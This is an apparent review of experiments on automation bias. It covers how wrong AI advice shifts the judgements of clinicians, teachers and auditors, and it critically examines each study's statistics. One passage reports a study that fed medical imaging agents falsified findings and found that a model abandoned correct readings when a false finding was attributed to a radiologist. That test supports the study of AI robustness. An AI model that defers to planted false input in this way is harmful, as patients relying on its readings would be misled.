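Many clinical judgements are estimates on a scale, and wrong advice can shift an estimate without replacing it. Psychologists call the influence of an initial figure on a later judgement anchoring. The pathology experiment from the first section, in which wrong AI estimates replaced correct assessments in about 7% of cases, also measured anchoring (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, *Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026).

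The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate on screen. The AI estimates, including the wrong ones, came from a working program. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because many images came from collections unlike the one it was trained on. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one common genetic test requires.

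Rosbach and colleagues modelled each expert's final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's earlier estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (weight 0.44). If an expert's earlier estimate was 20% and the AI's estimate was 40%, those weights alone would move the expert across the threshold, to about 29%.

The experts had only ten seconds for half of the images in each round. Under time pressure, the weight they gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. They changed a correct assessment to a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases in each condition. These wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with time pressure and 19 without it, but with only 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

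The weights probably overstate the AI's influence. The experts never made a second estimate without the AI, and a second unaided estimate would also have tended to agree with the AI's, because both depend on the same tissue. Some of the influence does seem to be real, since Rosbach and colleagues also found a weaker influence where the AI's estimate was poor. Giving the AI's estimate nearly half the weight is not necessarily a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a weight of about 50% is right for independent, well-meant advice, and that people usually give other people's advice a weight of only about 30%.

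### When outcomes contradict the AI

None of the participants in these experiments learned which of their answers were wrong. Doctors at work sometimes do, because they see whether a patient recovers, and they could use this to discover that an AI is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether they would.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity to it. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

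The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones.

Following an AI's advice can prevent people from seeing evidence of its mistakes. Suppose a physician follows the labels, treating all 30 "high" patients, of whom 21 recover, and none of the "low" patients, of whom 6 recover. An accurate AI could have produced the same record. To discover the mistake, the physician would have to treat some "low" patients against the AI's advice and see that 70% of them recover too. Similarly, lenders don't learn whether the applicants they reject would have repaid their loans.

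Following the labels only some of the time also produces misleading results. At the average treatment rates in the experiment, about 65% of the "high" patients and 48% of the "low" patients would recover. The physicians caused this difference by treating one group more often, but it seems to confirm that the AI was right.

Missing evidence cannot be the whole explanation, though, because most physicians could have compared recovery among the "low" and "high" patients they treated. The average physician treated about 17 of the 30 "low" patients, and about 12 of those would have recovered, the same proportion as among the treated "high" patients.

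In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for "high" patients and 47.2 for "low" ones, when the correct answer was zero for both. This time the "high" patients did not recover more often overall than the "low" ones, so the outcomes did not appear to confirm the labels.

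Some of these ratings may reflect how the physicians understood the question. Vinas and colleagues defined effectiveness as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it. In both experiments, though, the average rating for the "high" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Physicians who gave that percentage would seem to believe that a useless drug worked, when they had only reported how often treated patients recovered. This misunderstanding cannot explain why they rated the drug lower for the "low" patients, who recovered just as often when treated.

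The experiments do not show that AI labels are harder to unlearn than other labels. No group saw the patients without labels or with labels from a human specialist, and an earlier study by Vinas's team found the same pattern among members of the public when the instructions did not present the classification as AI-based. It was also reasonable for the physicians to give the labels some weight at the start, because they knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been sensible, but argue that the effectiveness ratings should still have reflected the outcomes.

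### Which findings survive the objections

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) objects that Dratsch's experiment used a simulated system that made far more errors than tools in clinical use, and that no patient could be harmed. These objections also partly apply to the other experiments.

The AI's error rate matters most when estimating total harm. Imaging Technology News (2025) describes an evaluation in which an AI's "elevated risk" category caught 74.4% of cancers on screening mammograms and wrongly included 13.7% of women without cancer. The Harvard researcher Jeremy Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), assumes that about 0.4% of women screened in North America have breast cancer. At those rates, the AI would miss about one cancer in every 1,000 mammograms. In Taib's experiment, the AI missed 14 in 60, more than 200 times that rate.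 The experiment is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many cancers a screening programme would miss.

It estimates how readers perform on cancers the AI has missed, but they could do worse in practice. Participants who see many AI errors in an hour have a chance to become suspicious, as Rainey's participants apparently did, while a radiologist who sees one missed cancer in 1,000 mammograms does not. Wolfe also points out that people overlook a larger share of cancers when cancers are rarer.

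The best evidence on total harm in screening comes from a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, in which 105,934 women received either AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. If readers had been overlooking many cancers that the AI left unmarked, more cancers should have been found between screening rounds, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. In that programme, any harm from automation bias was smaller than the benefit of the AI.

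The objection that some studies simulated the AI does not affect the main result. The Dratsch and Hedman studies used invented advice, but the Taib, Kim, Rosbach and Rainey studies used working programs that made their own errors. In all four of these, wrong output moved at least some judgements in the wrong direction. The size of the effect is much less certain. In the three studies that measured accuracy with and without wrong advice, wrong advice reduced accuracy by about 5 to 32 percentage points, so no single figure can be applied to a clinic.

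The effect of real patients on the results is harder to predict. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, but they can also make it harder to overrule a machine. Two of Kim's nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the program's marks for legal reasons even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), however, only 2 of 65 radiologists agreed that they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression. Questionnaire answers may differ from behavior, as they did for the pilots who shut down a working engine and later answered that an alert alone was not enough.

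There is also some evidence that professionals correct an AI more readily than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined second readers, who assess a mammogram after a first reader has given an opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the second readers' odds of reaching the correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from an AI as if it came from a person. However, the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, and these may have been easier to correct than missed cancers. Final accuracy was still lower with an AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%).

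### Does experience protect?

Experienced professionals usually do better than beginners when the AI is wrong, but they also do better without AI. To test whether experience protects people from wrong advice, researchers have to compare how much that advice lowers each group's accuracy. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but the study had no unaided readings, so it is unclear how much of that advantage they would have had without AI.

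Kim's study included unaided readings, and it offers the clearest sign that experience protects against wrong suggestions. When the program showed false alarms, the inexperienced radiologists' "certainly no aneurysm" ratings fell from 19 in 30 to 7 in 30, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. The very experienced radiologists gave 19 "certainly no aneurysm" ratings in 30 both with and without the program. However, each group had only three members. The inexperienced radiologists also gained the most when the program was right, finding 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

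In the pathology experiment, reliance on the AI averaged 0.51 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, so experts with more than 15 years relied on the AI about 0.18 less than those with under five. When the AI was wrong about a bone X-ray, students' accuracy fell by nearly 10 points and qualified radiographers' by about 4.

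In the eardrum experiment, by contrast, the most experienced doctors lost more accuracy than any other group when the AI was wrong. Their accuracy on the three photographs it misdiagnosed fell from 56% to 36%, although they still did better than the students, who fell from 35% to 17%. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the most experienced doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". They base this on a score that divides the number of right diagnoses people gave up after wrong advice by the number they kept. The most experienced doctors scored 0.9, which means they gave up about 47% of their right diagnoses. Eleven years in general practice may not have given them much experience with difficult eardrums, whereas Kim's most experienced readers were specialists in brain scans.

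Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the largest difference, but on very few decisions, in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. They gave 21 clinicians and trainees four children's records each, two of them with a program that underlined possible signs of autism and suggested a decision. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were right in none of four decisions (0%) and fully trained clinicians in four of six (67%). When the suggestion was right, trainees did slightly better, with 11 of 16 decisions correct compared with 9 of 16 for trained clinicians. The trained clinicians may have discounted good advice, or the difference could be chance.

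In one of the records for which the program wrongly suggested that the child did not have autism, the researchers had accidentally left a sentence stating that the child did. Only two of the six people who read that record with the program reached the right decision, but only three of the six who read it without the program did, so the program may have contributed little to the errors.

Experience may also help more against false alarms than against missing marks. A specialist can recognise a harmless loop in an artery when a program marks it, but nothing directs the specialist to a tumour that the program leaves unmarked. This would fit with Kim's very experienced radiologists, who resisted the false alarms, and Taib's screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience and still caught far fewer of the cancers that the program missed. But the two studies differed in many other ways,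 and neither tested both kinds of error on beginners and specialists in the same task.

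## Trials with wrong written advice

A language model can name a diagnosis, list the symptoms that fit it and suggest the next test, which gives a doctor more to check than a mark on a scan does. But when the diagnosis is wrong, this text also supplies an argument for the wrong answer. Researchers usually study how doctors respond by using vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients whose correct diagnosis is known.

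### Planted errors and trained doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

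Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer OpenAI models have since surpassed. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The other 22 received all six unmodified.

The doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors with the flawed recommendations also scored lower on their top-choice diagnosis, at 76.1% compared with 90.5%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

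These averages cover all six vignettes, but both groups had the same advice on three of them. If the planted errors affected only the other three, they lowered scores on those by about 28 points, twice the average loss. Individual scores also varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7), as one would expect if the errors lowered scores a lot on some vignettes and hardly at all on others.

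The true loss on the altered cases could be smaller or larger than 28 points. Doctors who noticed a planted error might have begun to doubt the good recommendations too, which would spread the loss over all six cases. Or they might have checked everything more carefully and done better on the unaltered cases, which would hide part of the loss on the altered ones.

NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the planted errors had no effect on the others, the doctors who consulted it lost about 40 points on each altered case.

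### What the 14 points measure

As in Dratsch's mammography experiment, nobody worked without AI, so the difference combines the harm from misleading advice with the loss of good advice. If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the altered cases, the unadjusted figures imply that doctors scored about 62% on those cases with flawed advice and 85% with good advice. The flawed advice lowered their score by about 8 points if they would have scored 70% without AI, but raised it by about 12 if they would have scored 50%.

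This is possible because a recommendation with a planted error may still contain useful material. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and up to three next steps. Language models write such lists easily, so a doctor who borrowed from a recommendation could gain points if it was good, or lose them in several places if it was flawed.

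An earlier trial by the same group gives a rough idea of how doctors might have done alone. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use language models worked on up to six vignettes in 75 minutes. Those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, and those who could also use a language model scored 71.4%.

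The unaided score of 42.6% is below the 62% that doctors apparently scored with flawed advice. The later vignettes may have been easier, since doctors given good advice on them scored 13.5 points higher than the model's users did in the earlier trial. Adding those points to the unaided score gives about 56%, which is still no higher than the flawed-advice score (about 57% if the adjusted difference is used). The comparison is crude because the doctors were different and the cases may have been too, but it gives no sign that the planted errors made doctors score lower than they would have without AI.

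Good advice doesn't always help this much. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant improvement when American doctors had access to GPT-4. If good advice had added little in Pakistan, most of the 14 points would reflect harm from the errors.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias. The randomisation shows that planted errors lowered scores compared with good advice, but calling this automation bias requires evidence that the doctors could have caught the errors. According to the university's other registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors are subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them. A group working without advice would have shown how often doctors got those cases right by themselves.

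The trial also can't show whether doctors without the 20-hour course would have lost more than 14 points, because every participant had taken it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later paper from the same group, tests a behavioural nudge against the bias.

### Agreeing with a wrong answer and adopting it

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to estimate how often doctors would make the AI's mistakes without seeing its advice. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases. A commercial assistant listened to each conversation and suggested diagnoses, questions and examinations. (The authors'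 affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes it.)

Doctors saw the assistant's suggestions in 140 randomly assigned consultations. In the other 120, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the doctor could not see them. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in an estimated 74.6% of consultations where they saw the suggestions and 62.3% where they did not.

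The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations in which doctors could see it. In 29 of these (57%), the doctor's first diagnosis was the same wrong one. Doctors probably reached some of these diagnoses on their own, because they also gave the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant in 19 of the 47 consultations (40%) in which its suggestion was wrong but hidden from them.

A doctor and a program can agree on a wrong answer because the same evidence misled them both. Either may mistake a blood clot in the lung for a strained muscle. The doctor has adopted the wrong advice only if they would have answered differently without it. At the rate of agreement when suggestions were hidden, doctors would have agreed with the wrong suggestion in about 21 of the 51 consultations anyway, so displaying it accounts for about eight of the 29 agreements.

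Even those eight are uncertain. The adjusted odds of agreeing with a wrong suggestion were 2.08 times as high when doctors could see it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.89 to 5.19, so the results are compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one. Cusacovich and colleagues call this a possible sign of overreliance, which seems fair. But they also interpret agreement with a visible wrong suggestion as adoption, and their own comparison suggests that this would greatly overcount adoption.

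The doctor could also influence the assistant, which based its suggestions only on the conversation the doctor was steering. A doctor who suspected the wrong disease early and asked only about its symptoms would have given the assistant evidence for that disease and little else. Seeing the suggestions could also change the doctor's questions, and therefore the assistant's next suggestions. The 51 and the 47 consultations are therefore not perfectly matched, even though chance decided in which of them the doctor saw the suggestions.

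The paper's counts also allow the same comparison for right suggestions, assuming that the main suggestion was right in all the remaining consultations.

| Doctor's first diagnosis | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Matched a right suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Matched a wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Seeing the suggestion raised participants' agreement with it by about 18 points when it was right and 16 points when it was wrong. In the eardrum experiment in the previous section, right and wrong advice also had effects of similar size.

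Agreement is still an indirect measure of harm, because a doctor who avoids the AI's wrong answer may give a different wrong answer. A more direct measure is how often doctors were right when the AI was wrong, which can be estimated by subtracting the matches with right suggestions from all the right first diagnoses. When the AI was wrong, doctors put the right diagnosis first in about 6 of 51 consultations with the suggestion visible (12%) and 14 of 47 with it hidden (30%). This estimate is based on only 20 right diagnoses, and the study was not designed to make this comparison. Some doctors who put a wrong diagnosis first also listed the right one lower down.

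The assistant seemed to raise accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of consultations and to lower it by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter. But the researchers judged a case's difficulty by how well doctors without suggestions did on it. If those few doctors happened to do well on a case, it would count as easy and leave the assisted doctors little room to do better, so chance could have produced some of this pattern.

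### Doctors who answered before seeing the advice

Researchers can observe more directly whether doctors adopt advice if each doctor answers before seeing it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each one, they saw an answer from CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and uses a language model to write an answer with citations. The physicians judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

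Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of these (35%). Physicians would probably have given up few of these answers without CORA's wrong advice. The study's counts imply that they gave up only 6 of the 473 right answers that CORA's advice matched, although the match may have made them more confident.

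The physicians also rejected much good advice. In 171 decisions they were wrong at first and CORA was right, and in 61 of these their final answer was still wrong. Underreliance therefore led to 61 wrong answers, and overreliance led to 17. By the same counts, CORA alone was right in 87.5% of decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. They followed wrong advice less often than right advice (35% compared with 64%), but they had far more chances to reject right advice because CORA was usually right.

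Chanda and colleagues argue that automation bias would push resistance to wrong advice towards zero, and report that the physicians resisted such advice in 65% of cases. This is a good argument against calling the physicians blindly deferential. But automation bias is a tendency, so it can do harm without affecting every decision.

When the physicians judged that at least one cited source supported CORA's wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they judged that none did. They also adopted right advice more often when it seemed to have support, in 93 of 121 cases compared with 17 of 50 when it did not.

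The physicians thus took a lack of supporting citations as a useful sign of error. Among questions rated by three physicians, CORA was right on 92.9% of those where most of the three saw a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. The sign did not warn physicians when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer. However, the researchers did not assign supporting and unsupporting citations at random, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that its citations supported it.

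Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, used a similar before-and-after design with 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for one case, used a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. Students who had done poorly at first gained the most.

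Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for that, because students rated how much the chatbot had influenced them, not whether it had helped. The study also compared students only with their own earlier answers, so it is unclear how many of the 26 would have got worse just by reconsidering the case.

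### Lower trust without rejection

People may accept a recommendation even when they doubt it. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study that measured both trust and acceptance in 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant saw 21 vignettes with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, of which 10 were right and 11 deliberately wrong. They accepted or rejected each recommendation and used a seven-point scale to rate their trust in it, its transparency and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether the recommendation was right, and won or lost points accordingly.

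Average trust was about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, but participants still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16%). The rejections include 50 unrecorded answers, all from a group that had only 45 seconds per vignette. Without those answers, participants accepted 52% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of right ones.

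The average trust ratings can be explained without assuming that nurses sensed something was wrong and went along with it. Participants accepted about 84% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones. Suppose they gave every recommendation they accepted the same trust rating, and every one they rejected a rating 2.3 points lower. Average trust would then be about 0.8 points lower for the wrong recommendations because participants rejected more of them, even though nobody accepted advice they distrusted. Choudhury and colleagues caution that their results do not establish that individuals recognised errors before accepting them.

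The 50% is also only the rate at which participants accepted wrong diagnoses. It doesn't show how often the advice changed their minds, because they never gave a diagnosis of their own. Some may have accepted a wrong diagnosis that they would have reached anyway, and others may have had no firm view. Diagnosis is not the main job of most nurses, and the researchers did not intend the task to test whether participants could diagnose patients independently. A nurse who accepted a wrong diagnosis for lack of training would be making an error, but not clearly showing automation bias. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their professional licences.

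The result is still worrying because participants learned after every vignette whether the AI had been right, so they had plenty of evidence that it was unreliable. It was wrong slightly more than half the time, and rejecting every recommendation would have earned more points than accepting every one. Knowing that a system often fails is not enough to identify which recommendations are wrong, and these participants apparently found many of the wrong ones plausible.

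### What vignettes leave out

The writer of a vignette has already decided which facts matter and put them in one place, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to ask about a symptom before seeing that it contradicts the AI's advice. Doctors in the Madrid study had to do some of this work themselves by questioning a simulated patient. But as Cusacovich and colleagues point out, virtual patients cannot fully reproduce pain, anxiety, poor memory, body language or an ambiguous physical examination. The doctors also faced no interruptions, and their mistakes could not harm a patient.

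Vignettes also remove many opportunities to catch a mistake. In practice, a doctor who is unsure about an AI diagnosis can order a blood test, ask a colleague or see the patient again next week. In Madrid, the doctors could not order laboratory tests or scans, and the researchers told them not to consult outside sources. Such a study counts a wrong first diagnosis as a final error, but with a real patient, a test result might correct it the next day. A wrong first diagnosis might also do more damage than a vignette can show, if the doctor orders only the tests that fit the AI's suggestion.

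Real decisions are often less definite than accepting or rejecting a recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues cite research on intensive care clinicians who accepted parts of an AI's treatment advice, rejected other parts or put off acting on it. A doctor might doubt an AI's diagnosis but still order the test it recommends, and the result could show that the diagnosis was wrong.

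## Experiments that change only the label: AI or human

A doctor who follows wrong advice from an AI might have followed the same advice from a colleague. Researchers test this with label experiments, in which they give everyone the same advice and evidence but tell one group that the advice came from an AI and the other that it came from a person. If one group follows the wrong advice more often, the reason must be what its members believe about the source.

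A label effect is only one part of the harm that wrong AI advice can do. Suppose professionals judge 70% of a set of cases correctly when they work alone, 45% when a colleague gives them wrong advice and 40% when an AI gives them the same wrong advice. The AI's advice has lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points, but 25 of those points come from seeing a wrong answer and only 5 from the AI label. The total harm could still be large if the label had no effect, or if it favoured the AI group because people are warier of machines.

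Experimenters can easily change more than the label by accident. Roy, Rashid and Mia tested AI agents, not professionals, in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). One model, Claude Opus 5, abandoned a correct reading of a medical image in 10 of 13 cases when a false finding came as a statement attributed to a radiologist, and in 1 of 13 when it came from an image-analysis tool. But the two findings arrived in different formats, and the agent saw the tool's finding only if it chose to use the tool. Roy and colleagues therefore do not attribute the difference to the label.

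### Marks that were too harsh or too lenient

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a label experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's work in a subject the teacher taught, with a list showing which of its five parts were right. The work already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed either to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh scenario, where four parts were right, and 2 in the lenient scenario, where only one was. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

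The main measure, the grading fairness gap, is the absolute difference between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who kept the 5 would have a gap of 3 in either scenario, and one who raised the harsh mark to 7 would have a gap of 1.

| Scenario | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
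| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

With the harsh mark, the AI label widened the gap by about 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or 14%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

The label made no detectable difference when the mark was lenient. This result alone does not show that the direction of the error matters, because the interval includes an increase as large as the one for the harsh mark. An analysis of both scenarios together provides better evidence, since it found that the label's effect differed significantly between them.

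Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a news article about the study, reports that the AI label made teachers less likely to correct the harsh mark. The average gap does not show this directly, because it would also widen if just as many teachers corrected the mark but by less.

Keeping the suggested mark of 5 would have left a gap of 3. Teachers who thought a colleague had made the harsh error left almost half of that gap in place on average. The AI label accounts for less than a fifth of the gap among teachers who were told the harsh mark came from AI. The rest is not necessarily deference, since some teachers may have given the five parts unequal weight, and no group marked the work without seeing a suggested mark.

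The teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the right answers, so the experiment is a good test of deference. It is a poor guide to how many errors teachers would catch in ordinary marking, where, as Goulas and colleagues acknowledge, ambiguity and fatigue could change the result in either direction. Because the suggested mark was always wrong, the experiment also could not show whether the AI label makes teachers more willing to accept correct marks. The same researchers have registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), to measure whether teachers can tell good AI advice from bad.

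### Which teachers deferred

In the harsh scenario, the label effect was statistically significant among teachers younger than 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated themselves highly on technology (0.49). It was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology.

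Monash Business School quotes Megalokonomou as saying it is concerning that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. However, the paper cautions that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including by age, so the true effects in those groups may not differ.

The label effect compares how teachers treat an AI's mark with how they treat a colleague's, so even a real difference between the groups would not show that younger teachers catch fewer AI errors. For example, older teachers might have an average gap of 1.7 under both labels, while younger teachers might have a gap of 1.2 with a colleague's mark and 1.6 with an AI's. The younger teachers would then show the larger label effect but still correct the AI slightly better.

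### Did teachers take harshness for competence?

After marking, the teachers rated the grader on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and whether they understood its reasoning, using a scale from −5 to 5. They rated the AI well below the colleague in both scenarios, by around 2 points on several of these qualities when the mark was lenient. On the same scale, their average willingness to let AI grade students was −1.03. Despite these low ratings, they corrected less of the harsh error when they thought an AI had made it.

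Goulas and colleagues suggest that people take harshness as a sign of competence, an idea they connect to a 1983 study of how people perceive negative evaluators. Their evidence is that people rated the AI as less able than the human, but by a smaller margin when the mark was harsh.

The ratings better fit a slightly different explanation, in which the AI's disadvantage seems to have shrunk because teachers thought less of the harsh colleague, not because they thought more of the harsh AI. According to the paper, teachers rated the human grader differently in the harsh and lenient scenarios but rated the AI about the same in both. Averaged over the two labels, they also rated the lenient grader as more able (1.03) than the harsh one (0.67). Teachers may have seen a harsh mark as unfair and in need of correction when it came from a colleague, but as the application of a rule when it came from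 an AI.

A mediation analysis estimates how much of the label's effect passes through a particular perception. In the harsh scenario, perceived ability appeared to account for 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares total more than 100% because the perceptions overlap, so they can't be separate causes. In the lenient scenario, the AI's lower ratings on all five qualities were associated with stronger correction of its mark.

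The researchers collected these ratings after the teachers had chosen a mark, so that the ratings would not influence the marks. But a teacher who had just left the 5 unchanged might then rate the grader as able in order to justify that decision. Goulas and colleagues therefore call the mediation results suggestive.

The paper's explanation of the 73% also conflicts with another of its results. The explanation requires the AI label to have raised perceived ability, but teachers rated humans as more able than AI in both scenarios. If the label lowered perceived ability, the 73% would mean that teachers left more of the grader's error in place when they thought less of the grader, the opposite of what the paper proposes. Random assignment supports the finding that the label changed the marks, but the reason remains unclear. The group's planned study of AI training for teachers, *Does AI training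 increase teacher productivity?* (2026), will vary how strict the AI's recommendations are, which should give a more direct test.

### Physicians who followed wrong advice under either label

An older experiment found no such effect of the label. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading such images. Each X-ray came with written findings and a diagnosis, which were right for six cases and wrong for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as performing as well as experts in the field.

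Radiologists performed about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. Right advice made the odds of a correct diagnosis about 11 times as high among radiologists and about 7 times as high among the others. Labeling the advice as AI or human changed the odds by an estimated factor of about 1.4 in each group, which could be due to chance. A modest label effect is possible, but it would be far smaller than the effect of wrong advice.

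About 28% of the radiologists accepted both pieces of wrong advice and about the same share rejected both, which implies that radiologists accepted roughly half of the wrong advice overall. Among the other physicians, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both, which implies about 62% overall. Both groups' diagnoses may have been worse than these figures suggest, because the researchers counted any disagreement with wrong advice as correct, whatever the physician proposed instead. The study also had no comparison group that worked without advice.

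Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no less likely to follow it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a diagnosis from any source may anchor physicians and lead them to look for features that confirm it. If so, physicians would make nearly the same mistakes if a human gave them the same advice.

### Audit evidence from an AI

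Auditors check whether a company's accounts are fair, including estimates such as how much a bank will lose on bad loans. Specialists at the audit firm often produce a competing estimate. No one knows the right figure, so in label experiments on auditing, researchers measure how far the auditor would move the company's figure towards the specialists' instead of counting correct answers.

In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford and colleagues examined whether auditors discount evidence more when it comes from an AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives results for 170 senior auditors at the four largest firms. The auditors read that a bank might have overstated its earnings by $28 million, according to either human specialists at their firm or the firm's AI system. The researchers also varied whether the bank had based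 its own estimate on a structured method using market data or on its staff's judgement.

Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, gave 98 audit managers a similar case about an insurer's reserve for claims, again with $28 million in dispute. They varied whether the specialist's report explained its assumptions briefly or in detail.

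| Study | Condition | Average adjustment, human specialist | Average adjustment, AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* | Client's method structured | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* | Client's method based on judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |
| Commerford and Holman | Brief explanation | $19.2 million | $12.8 million |
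| Commerford and Holman | Detailed explanation | $15.7 million | $16.7 million |

In each experiment, auditors gave the AI less weight under only one condition. They proposed much smaller adjustments if the evidence came from an AI and either the bank's method looked structured or the specialist's report was brief. Otherwise the label made no significant difference. Discounting the AI was probably a mistake in the bank case, because the materials contained signs that management was biased. With the structured method, for example, the bank had used only the two most favourable of three property price indices.

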